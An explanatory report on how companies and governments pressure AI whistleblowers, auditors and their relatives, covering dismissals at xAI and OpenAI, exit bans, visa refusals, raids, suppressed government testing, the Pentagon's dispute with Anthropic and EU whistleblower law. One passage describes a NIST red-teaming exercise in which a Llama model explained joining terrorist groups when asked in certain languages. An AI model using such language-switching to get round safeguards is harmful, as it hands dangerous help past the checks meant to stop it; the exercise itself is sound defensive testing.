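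To win on the Labor Code claims, Kim has to connect his warnings to specific laws. His lawyers cite California consumer law, a state Government Code provision against discrimination by AI systems, and a federal ban on teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction. The cited part of that ban applies when the teacher knows the learner intends a violent crime, which a chatbot company will rarely know about a user. Kim doesn't have to prove xAI broke any of these laws, only that he had reasonable cause to think so. An engineer who had warned only that a future model might escape human control would find it much harder to name a relevant law.

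The timing supports Kim, and so would testimony from Hendrycks that Ba's reasons kept changing. However, Kim had been complaining for nine months by then, and in July xAI had let him work on safety full time. His own account also suggests a motive other than retaliation. Musk had just belittled Ba's knowledge to one of Ba's subordinates, so Ba may have wanted to remove a rival, whatever the rival worked on. A jury might find the two motives inseparable, since Kim had gained Musk's attention through his findings. Hendrycks is also not a detached witness, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that appointed Kim as its president the week before Kim sued.

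In October 2025 Kim announced his departure in a cheerful public post that praised xAI's tools (Bellan, 2026, *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*). The defense may quote the post, but people who have just lost a job often write politely about their former employer. Kim filed his suit three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could hurt the company most. A plaintiff would have reason to choose that week whether the case was strong or weak.

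Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Ba had left xAI by then, and Bellan's report included no comment from him. News coverage through mid-October did not mention a formal answer in court or a ruling.

The New York City Council questioned SpaceX about the dismissal at hearings on AI safety in October 2026. The company missed the first session, and CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) reported that it appeared at the next one after a subpoena. Kim testified there that his boss had dismissed safety work as useless and that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features, an accusation that goes beyond his complaint. According to Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026), Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government relations manager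 at SpaceX, answered a question about his dismissal with "I do not know about that incident". Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. A government relations manager would probably have heard of such a widely reported lawsuit, but she may well have known nothing about why Ba dismissed Kim. Her answer neither confirmed nor contradicted his account.

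### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan Altman announced in October 2025 to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety, and that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections.

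OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was dismissing her over sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false" in a statement quoted in The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*, that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

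The order of events is weaker evidence than it looks. A policy executive's job is to find fault with planned products, so she would almost certainly have had a recent objection on record whenever OpenAI dismissed her. The company's stated reason is also weak evidence, because outsiders can hardly tell a real discrimination complaint from a pretext. An employer with a real complaint would have to act on it and would usually keep the details private, while one looking for an excuse would want an accusation that damages the employee's reputation and that outsiders cannot check.

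Investigators inside the company could more easily tell whether Beiermeister was penalized because of a male colleague's complaint or because of her objections to adult mode. They could find out when he complained, whether that was before anyone knew of her objections, and whether the managers who judged his complaint were also in charge of adult mode. They could also compare the penalty with how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against people who supported its launches. Even then, they might find that both reasons contributed, because a manager can act more eagerly on a genuine complaint against someone who has been slowing down a product. Courts have rules for deciding such cases, but the press reports mention no lawsuit by Beiermeister, and without one she cannot compel OpenAI to hand over its records.

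OpenAI has had similar disputes with researchers. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent board members a memo warning that the company was not protecting its models well enough against theft by foreign spies. OpenAI accused him of leaking information. He said that he had only shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comments, and that OpenAI had cited the memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him over his security concerns. The three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 were also accused of mishandling information. Several such disputes at one company are a reason for an independent body to examine them together, but they do not prove retaliation. A large company dismisses many people, and safety researchers handle sensitive material and talk to outsiders more than most employees do.

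### Leaving in order to speak

Many insiders avoid the risk of dismissal by resigning first. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". Some colleagues who still worked there backed him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) presented their support as a change from earlier resignations. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

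Hubinger's reply is evidence that a senior employee can openly criticize an AI company while working for it. It is weaker evidence about junior staff, whom a company can replace more easily, or about someone who wants to disclose a particular failure rather than agree with a general warning. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz writes that current employees of AI companies seldom discuss extreme risks in public, mainly because of cultural pressure and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. That is a commentator's opinion, but it and Hubinger's reply could both be true if the company treats senior staff differently or enforces its rules unevenly.

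Even when the employer behaves well, an employee who resigns gives up a salary and any unvested equity, and loses access to the records and meetings that made their warning worth hearing. Six months later, they may no longer know whether the company has fixed the problem.

### What staff say about internal reporting

Individual cases can't show how many employees keep a concern to themselves, but interviews offer some clues. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports on interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies, many of whom did not know, understand or trust the official ways to report a concern. One interviewee said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about them. Another expected that using the official route would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The campaigners give no sample size with these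 remarks, and people who agree to talk to a campaign for better whistleblowing policies may be unhappier than their colleagues, so the interviews don't show how common such distrust is.

Figures are available for workers in general. In a survey of more than 1,000 Americans for Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026), a third said fear of negative consequences would stop them from reporting problems at work. The law firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the subject. The accounting firm EY surveyed 5,464 people, from board members to ordinary staff, in 53 countries and territories between October 2023 and January 2024. Among those who had used an internal hotline, 54% said they had felt pressure not to (Insurance Journal, 2024). This figure excludes people who gave in to the pressure and never called.

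AI staff could be more willing to speak up than these workers because other companies are eager to hire them, or less willing because they have more equity to lose. The surveys cannot show which is true.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four AI companies said their policies protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if they can't be certain that anyone broke a rule. Such a policy helps only employees who know about it and believe it. Subtle retaliation is also hard for any policy to prevent, because a manager who gives someone duller projects or a slower promotion leaves much less evidence than one who dismisses them.

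### The cases nobody hears about

The known cases are not a fair sample of what happens to people who raise concerns. If a company silences someone, there is no lawsuit and no news story. OpenAI's exit agreements silenced former staff without publicity until Vox reported on them. Private settlements can also hide disputes. The people who come forward often risk less than their colleagues would. Kim, for instance, sued after finding a senior job elsewhere. A contractor who labels training data, or an engineer whose visa depends on the job, would take a greater risk.

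Public accusations can also be wrong. Someone fired for poor work or misconduct may believe that an earlier safety report was the real cause, or may say so to gain sympathy or a settlement. Employers often don't comment on personnel matters, so a false accusation can go unanswered for a long time.

Counting reported cases of retaliation can make the worse employer look better. Suppose that twenty people at each of two companies discover a serious danger. The first company lets them talk, and three speak publicly. One later loses her job in an unrelated reorganization and blames her report. The second company quietly threatens all twenty, and none of them speaks. A news search would find one case of alleged retaliation at the first company and none at the second.

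Better records inside companies would reduce this problem. Anthropic has made its whistleblowing policy public. Karl Koch, founder of the whistleblower support group AIWI, told Transformer in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that he hoped to see a commitment to publish how often staff use internal channels and how the company handles their reports. It would also help to know how many staff who reported a concern still worked there a year later, compared with similar colleagues who had not reported one. A company with few reports might have few problems or frightened staff, but an unusually high departure rate among those who did report would be difficult to explain away.

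## How can a government put pressure on auditors and reporters?

A government has powers over an auditor that no company has. It can arrest people, stop them at a border, search their office, withdraw a license or declare their results secret. It can also press the developer to deny the auditor access. Governments have used these powers on investigators, researchers and statisticians in other fields, and have used a few of these powers on people who build or test AI.

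As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a state arresting, charging or restricting the travel of an AI auditor or an AI company's incident reporter over a finding. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes more ordinary difficulties about who will pay evaluators and how much companies will let them see. The Human Rights Research Center's *AI Safety Protester Jailed* reports that an AI safety protester, rather than an auditor, went to jail in 2026.

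The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring. Most of the well-known evaluators are small, work in the United States or Britain, and have published little that would hurt a government. Some detentions stay hidden for a while, and a researcher who is refused a visa may never learn the real reason. Cases from other fields can show how each power works, but they are weak evidence of how likely a government is to use it on an AI auditor.

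### Arrest and prosecution

Governments can prosecute auditors and reporters under espionage and secrecy laws. These laws penalize giving information to someone who isn't entitled to it, so the accuracy of a finding is usually no defense. Some of these laws are very broad. Article 275 of Russia's criminal code, for example, covers financial, technical or advisory help to unfriendly foreign states and organizations.

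Russia used that article against Ruslan Stoyanov, who led the team at the security company Kaspersky Lab that investigated computer break-ins. Digital Trends' *Russia arrests Kaspersky Labs security investigator on treason charges* reported that even giving the FBI technical insights about malicious software might break the law. Kaspersky said the case concerned a period before he joined the company. In 2019 a Moscow court sentenced him to 14 years after a closed trial, so outsiders can't judge the evidence. AI evaluators in different countries also exchange technical findings, and a similar law could be used against them.

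A visiting researcher can face the same danger. Min Zin, an American citizen, co-founded a think tank that studies Myanmar and publishes analyses of Chinese infrastructure projects there. He disappeared in June 2026 on his way to an academic event in Kunming, China. According to Scholars at Risk (2026), China's foreign ministry announced on June 12 that he was detained on suspicion of espionage and endangering national security. An appeal on his behalf in The Washington Times (2026) said that China had held him for more than 113 days without access to his lawyers, and that no evidence supported the charge. His research may have prompted the arrest, but no public evidence confirms this.

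A government can prosecute someone over an unwelcome measurement, as Greece did with Andreas Georgiou. He took over the national statistics office in 2010, during the country's debt crisis, and raised the official estimate of the 2009 budget deficit from 13.6% to 15.4% of GDP. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, accepted his figures, but critics accused him of inflating the deficit to justify the spending cuts that foreign lenders demanded. In 2013 prosecutors charged him with a serious crime against the state's interests. The courts repeatedly cleared him and reopened the case before dropping that charge for good in 2019.

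In 2017 an Athens court convicted Georgiou on a lesser charge, sending the figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of the office's board, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. Georgiou argued that European rules on statistics left this decision to him alone. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied him a fair trial, because its highest court never explained why it would not refer the question to the EU's court.

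Georgiou's conviction did not depend on whether the deficit figures were right. An audit of an AI company involves many approvals and confidentiality rules, and a hostile prosecutor would need to find only one breach. But Georgiou was a public official measuring his own government's finances, so his position was closer to that of staff at a state AI institute than a private evaluator's.

Some arrests at AI companies concern ordinary security offenses. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, OpenAI found the device plugged into the back of a television. Investigators later found a similar one in his bag. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had seen no sign that he took model weights (the numbers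 that make up a trained model), source code or customer data. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he pleaded not guilty.

Nothing in the public account suggests that he had reported a danger or was collecting evidence for an auditor. The news came within days of OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, but the accusations are too different to treat the cases as one campaign. The alleged conduct would alarm any employer, whatever the executives were discussing.

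The same law could still apply to an incident reporter. Suppose an engineer secretly recorded managers agreeing to hide a failed safety test from a regulator. California generally forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, so she could face charges even if the recording proved her right.

### Exit bans and visa refusals

An exit ban stops someone from leaving a country, often without a charge or trial, and many people learn they are under one only at the airport. China has gone furthest in controlling the travel of people who work on AI. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from going.

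By May 2026, the advice had become a requirement for some people. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that government agencies had begun telling certain founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any overseas trip. Beijing has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and executives at state firms, but it had rarely done so for people at private companies. Officials chose people by their perceived importance to the country, not just by rank or employer. The report relied on anonymous sources, who said the aim was to prevent technology leaks. The industry ministry did not respond to a request for comment.

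Authorities also barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while officials investigated its $2 billion sale to Meta. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. In September 2026, authorities extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). It was still unclear how many people the restrictions covered.

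Separate rules on exit bans took effect on September 15. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes the state-run China Daily as saying that officials may stop people suspected of "violating export control or technology trade rules" if this could endanger the country's industry or technology. The rules' official purpose is to standardize border management and protect national security and development.

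No report connects any of these restrictions to a safety finding, but they would put pressure on someone who had one. A Chinese engineer who needs permission to attend a conference in Singapore has a reason not to annoy the officials who grant it. If an auditor took test records abroad, an official might also treat the records as controlled technology. Export controls have legitimate uses, so the auditor would have trouble proving that the official was really acting because of the finding.

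A government can also refuse a foreign auditor a visa, which keeps them away from the company, the witnesses or the courtroom. It needs very little to justify a refusal. US immigration law, for instance, lets the secretary of state exclude foreigners whose presence could have serious consequences for foreign policy.

In December 2025 the State Department used this power against five Europeans: Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen the EU's rules for online platforms; Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford, head of the Global Disinformation Index; and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of leading efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions. European governments condemned the decision. X had already sued Ahmed's organization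 over its reports. Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident who lived in the United States with his American wife and child. He went to court, and within two days a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

The administration argued that the five did more than study platforms. The Global Disinformation Index rated news sites for advertisers, who could then withdraw their money, and Breton had been a regulator with the power to threaten fines. But much of the work of Ahmed's group was testing what a platform allowed and publishing the results, and AI evaluators do similar work. A government that disliked an evaluator's results could describe the evaluation as an attempt to force a company to censor its model.

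That month the State Department also told its consulates to examine the careers of people applying for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers were to look for past work in fields such as content moderation, fact-checking and online safety, and could refuse applicants they judged to have helped censor Americans. Many AI safety staff hold or need these visas, and some have worked on trust and safety teams, which handle these subjects.

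People already in the country can lose their immigration status through their employer. Furkan Dölek, a Turkish physicist, reported radiation exposure and other hazards at Fermilab, a US government physics laboratory where he worked through Virginia Tech. By his account, the university suspended him, his research visa was then revoked, and immigration officers detained him near the Canadian border in 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *Detained Turkish physicist exposes labor abuses at US fermilab* relied largely on his own statements. If they are accurate, the government may not have been retaliating, since his employer's decision was enough to expose him to immigration enforcement.

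Officials can also search people at borders. In September 2023, federal agents stopped Sam Curry, an American security researcher, at a Washington airport as he returned from Japan. They questioned him about a phishing campaign, searched his unlocked phone and ordered him to testify before a grand jury. Prosecutors later dropped the matter, according to Whittaker's *Security researcher warns of chilling effect after feds search phone at airport* (2023). The agents may simply have mistaken an investigator for a suspect. Such a mistake would do immediate harm if the investigator were an auditor, because a phone can hold the names of everyone who has confided in its owner.

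### Raids and licenses

A government can raid an auditor's office, arresting staff and seizing their notes, including anything that identifies insiders. A raid can stop an audit in a single day. On March 20, 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors and other clients. They detained its five staff there, all Chinese citizens, and shut the office.

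China's foreign ministry said Mintz was suspected of operating illegally. A few months later, Beijing's statistics bureau fined the firm about $1.5 million for carrying out "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval. Mintz said it had the licenses it needed. Journalists reported that the firm had looked into possible forced labor in supply chains connected to Xinjiang, but the authorities did not give this as the reason. In March 2025, Mintz announced that all five employees were free. They had spent up to two years in custody.

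The Mintz case most closely resembles what an AI auditor might face in a country that wanted to keep foreigners from examining its companies. The firm did private, fact-finding work for clients abroad. The detained employees were locals rather than the American partners, who could leave or stay away. An evaluator with an office in Beijing would probably depend on local staff too.

The fine also shows that when the law requires approval to ask questions, an official who dislikes the answers can retaliate by challenging the approval. Under some proposals for AI audits, the government would designate independent verification organizations, which are AI auditors it considers qualified to assess risks. Designation keeps out incompetent auditors and ones that companies have bought. But an auditor whose income depends on designation could lose nearly all its clients if an official suspended it,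 and the official could always cite some lapse in standards as the reason.

Governments may already have this power informally. In mid-2026 US officials began deciding which organizations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The companies had previously chosen these partners themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. If The Next Web is right, officials could shut out an evaluator without a hearing or a written refusal.

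### Keeping findings secret

A government can most easily suppress findings that it owns. The US government can classify information that it produces, owns or controls, and can prosecute staff with security clearances who reveal it. A private evaluator that tests a public model with its own money mostly falls outside these rules. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because US law treats certain information about their design as secret no matter who produces it. An evaluator that tests whether a model can help design a nuclear bomb could therefore get results it would be a crime to publish.

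Secrecy is sometimes the right choice, because a report on how a model broke into a power company's network could help the next attacker. But the public then has to trust the people who hold the report, who may have other reasons to keep it secret.

The main American example involves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. CAISI kept testing internally. Officials also had it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.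 A White House spokeswoman said the administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

In November the unit, by then renamed, had still not resumed publishing, and a White House office had asked the unit's officials to report to it informally. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report, attributes this to two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. Critics feared that the White House could change or suppress the unit's results. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the unit influence and money. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

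CAISI's leaders have been easy to remove. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. Some officials attributed this to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. A successor resigned after a few months. The next director will know that the post offers little protection, even though losing it because of a former employer is different from losing it because of a finding.

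The halt applied to good and bad results alike, and no report says that a particular result led to it. By the test set out earlier, it does not look like coercion over a verdict. But it removed one of the few sources of public evidence that could be published without a company's permission.

In October 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, ran a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia in which about 40 researchers attacked AI systems. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for instance, would explain how to join terrorist groups if asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. NIST never published the completed report. People familiar with it told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly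 kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

If that account is true, the officials censored themselves before anyone had threatened them. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. One participant suspected that the report was held back because of how it treated diversity. If so, officials suppressed the safety findings because of a political concern about another part of the report.

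A government can also keep its testing methods secret. In August 2026 the White House said it had no plans to publish its framework for vetting advanced models before release, and it shared the details only with selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the framework, an outside auditor who disagrees with the government's verdict on a model can't tell whether the government used different tests or interpreted the same results differently.

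### Pressing the developer instead

A government may be able to stop an audit without contacting the auditor, by putting pressure on the developer. Developers depend on governments for contracts, export permission and goodwill, and can end an evaluator's access at any time.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from Cairncross's office and that a British official confirmed it. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain American organizations.

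A senior US official gave two reasons: the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this was the policy for every new advanced model. However, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* noted that the institute's director had told a parliamentary committee that his staff tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements can be true if American testers had seen Astra first.

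On October 11 The Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news the next day. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Auditors outside government, such as METR or Apollo, would have no minister to lobby for them.

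The United States had already used a stronger tool that summer, an export control order. On June 12, Anthropic announced that the order required it to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The government lifted the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

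Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a possible way around the model's safeguards) did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, according to ClearanceJobs' *AI developer Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 platforms* (2026). The order targeted the models rather than the people testing them, but a rule based on nationality would exclude a British evaluator and a foreign researcher working for an American evaluator. Developers could also become more nervous about auditors if a single reported weakness can take a product off the market for weeks.

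### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented example of how much a state can harm an AI developer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September, the department insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The talks collapsed early in 2026. On March 4, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk under two laws, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The label stops defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

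The government argues that the armed forces can't rely on a tool whose maker decides what it will refuse to do. It feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by the contract. Anthropic replies that it was open about both limits and that the Pentagon was punishing it for speaking about AI safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military should make operational decisions, but argues that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The label has traditionally applied to foreign adversaries.

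Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one as a violation of free speech. She wrote that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor's honest enforcement of its own restrictions.

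Anthropic asked the court in October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance. The request was still undecided two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

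The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about an audit finding, and there is no report that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop or silence an evaluator. The law is also poorly suited to use against auditors, since most of them don't supply technology to the armed forces.

Still, the case suggests how an auditor could lose access without any official action against it. Anthropic fought for two restrictions it regarded as matters of principle. A developer facing the same threat over an evaluator might well decide that one contract with a nonprofit was not worth defending, and could truthfully say that it had simply not renewed it. The evaluator would have no government order to challenge in court.

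The appeals court's reasoning could also give developers that sell to the military a reason not to have auditors check whether a model is safe for military tasks. Suppose an auditor finds that a model is unsafe for a certain military task, and the developer makes the model refuse that task. Under the majority's reading, the refusal could help justify excluding the developer from defense work, even if the auditor was right.

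## Why threaten relatives and colleagues, and does the law cover them?

An auditor or incident reporter who would accept losing a job over a safety finding may still back down if a relative or colleague would suffer for it. Companies and governments can therefore apply pressure by threatening those people. The documented cases come from politics, journalism and ordinary workplaces, not from AI auditing. The nearest example in the AI industry is China's rule that some AI executives' families need approval to travel, though the rule has no known link to a safety finding.

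### Why associates make good targets

Adamson and Tsourapas (2020), in *At Home and Abroad*, describe "coercion-by-proxy", in which a state threatens or harms someone on its own territory to control someone outside it. They argue that the method has few downsides for the state. Police who question a critic's mother in their own country usually don't violate another state's sovereignty or make headlines, as agents would if they kidnapped the critic in London. States can also monitor social media and private messages to find out whom a critic cares about.

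Suppose an evaluator in London has a contract with a right of appeal and an employer that would pay for her lawyers. Her brother, who lives in the country where they grew up, has neither. The police there can summon him about his taxes without mentioning her audit. She will understand the threat, but a court would need proof that the officials knew about the audit, knew he was her brother and summoned him for that reason, and the evidence would be in a foreign police station.

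Adamson and Tsourapas distinguish between punishing a target, deterring them from acting and compelling them to act. After Mohamed Ali, an Egyptian whistleblower in exile, published a video alleging government corruption, the authorities raided his company's Cairo offices and arrested at least seven employees. In Tajikistan, police told the father of the journalist Humayra Bakhtiyar to persuade her to come home or lose his job as a schoolteacher. Chinese police arranged a call to a Uyghur worker in the Netherlands from his brother's phone, then demanded information about other Uyghurs there and threatened to take the brother. An official could use the same method to make an auditor name the insiders who had talked.

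Companies can usually pressure only people they employ or do business with. In AI, that may include a reporter's spouse, because couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in the industry, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

### How often governments target relatives

Nobody has a reliable count of threats against relatives and colleagues. Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, keeps a database of transnational repression, meaning governments' attempts to silence people abroad. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) reports 126 new incidents in 2025, 1,375 incidents since 2014, and at least 54 governments that have tried to silence dissidents abroad. But the database includes only direct, physical incidents such as detentions, deportations and assaults, so it leaves out threats to a critic's parents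 at home.

Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2023) nevertheless ranks coercion by proxy among the most common tactics. Gorokhovskaia, the organization's research director, says the database leaves out a "whole universe" of digital and indirect repression. NewEurasia's *‘Escalating efforts’* notes that such cases are harder to track and validate.

Interviews give a rough idea of the scale. In 2025 ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, and its media partners interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted. Half said that police or state security officials had intimidated and interrogated their relatives in China. Several said this happened within hours of a protest or public event. The reporters found that the tactics described matched those in a 2004 police textbook, confidential guidelines from 2013, secretly recorded interrogations, and calls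 and messages between 11 security officers and nine targets. This makes the accounts more credible.

The figure of one half applies to people China had already targeted, so it doesn't show the risk for everyone who criticizes the government, let alone for AI researchers. It could also be too low for the targets themselves, because people silenced by a threat are less likely to talk to a journalist. *Going after the family* (Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy, 2022) draws on 246 interviews with activists from Syria, Iran, Egypt and Libya. It is useful for understanding how governments punish families, but interviews with activists can't supply a general rate either.

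Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, cites official Chinese accounts of more than 12,000 forced returns from over 120 countries and regions between 2014 and 2023. The main method was "persuade to return", which combines pressure on relatives in China with threats to the target abroad. The total includes returns by other methods, so it is not a count of threatened families.

Some targets had done nothing resembling political activism. Saudi authorities arrested five members of one family in 2023, three years after relatives in the United States had sued the government over a commercial dispute. Courts can also punish relatives. CIVICUS Lens reports that the father of Anna Kwok, an exiled Hong Kong activist, received an eight-month sentence in February 2026 after trying to cash in her education savings policy.

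Threatening relatives often works. Many activists abroad have stopped their advocacy because they fear for their families, according to an interview in CIVICUS Lens' *Democratic states have been slow to recognise Chinese transnational repression*.

Nearly all these governments were pressuring their own citizens or former citizens. An auditor with no family or staff in such a country has much less to fear than one whose parents live there. Foreign auditors with local employees are also at risk, as the raid on the Mintz Group's Beijing office suggests. A government could influence an American manager by threatening those employees, and Freedom House's database would probably not record it.

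### An illustrative calculation

In an example with invented numbers and arbitrary units, a reporter expects to lose 100 herself if she speaks up, and expects her relatives to lose 150. She counts their losses as heavily as her own, and will report only if the total loss after any compensation is no more than 100.

| What the law restores | Her remaining loss | Relatives' remaining loss | Total |
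|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| 80% of her loss | 20 | 150 | 170 |
| All of her loss | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 80% of everyone's loss | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| The same, but relatives win only half their cases | 20 | 90 | 110 |

A law that restores 80% of the reporter's own loss leaves 170 of the original 250. She stays silent even if the law compensates her in full. If it also covers her relatives at 80%, the remaining loss falls to 50 and she reports. But if her relatives can prove their cases only half the time, the remaining loss averages 110 and she stays silent again. A law that protects only the reporter also gives an opponent a reason to target her relatives instead.

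The calculation assumes that money can replace every loss. A payment can make up for a sister's lost salary, but it can't give back a year that a father spent in detention. The Iranian journalist Masih Alinejad said officials took her father in nine times and told him she was morally corrupt, and that he no longer speaks to her. Compensation may also arrive years after the reporter has had to decide whether to go ahead. And a reporter who chooses to risk her own career may also be risking the careers of relatives who never agreed to it.

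### Connected persons in EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect people who report certain breaches of EU law. Article 4(4) extends its protective measures, "where relevant", to three groups:

- facilitators, who confidentially help someone to report in a work-related context;
- third persons connected with the reporter "who could suffer retaliation in a work-related context", such as colleagues or relatives;
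- legal entities that the reporter owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work.

Colleagues and relatives are only examples of the second group, so a friend could qualify too. The group is limited by the connection to work. In recital 41, part of the explanatory preamble, the European Union describes protected relatives as people who themselves have a work-related connection with the reporter's employer, customer or recipient of services. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them as the articles do.

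A reporter's sister would therefore be protected if the same AI company dismissed her, and probably if one of its customers dismissed her at the company's request. The directive would not protect a brother who teaches at a school if the police harassed him, because its purpose is to protect people who depend economically on the organization they report. This leaves out most of what governments do to the families of exiles. One draft treaty on AI would go further by explicitly protecting "Associated Persons".

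Connected persons also have a weaker position in court than reporters. Article 21(8) entitles both to full compensation. But under Article 21(5), once reporters show that they made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its action. That presumption covers only harm to "the reporting person". Unless national law is more generous, a reporter's dismissed sister may have to prove the company's motive herself.

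### The dismissed fiancé

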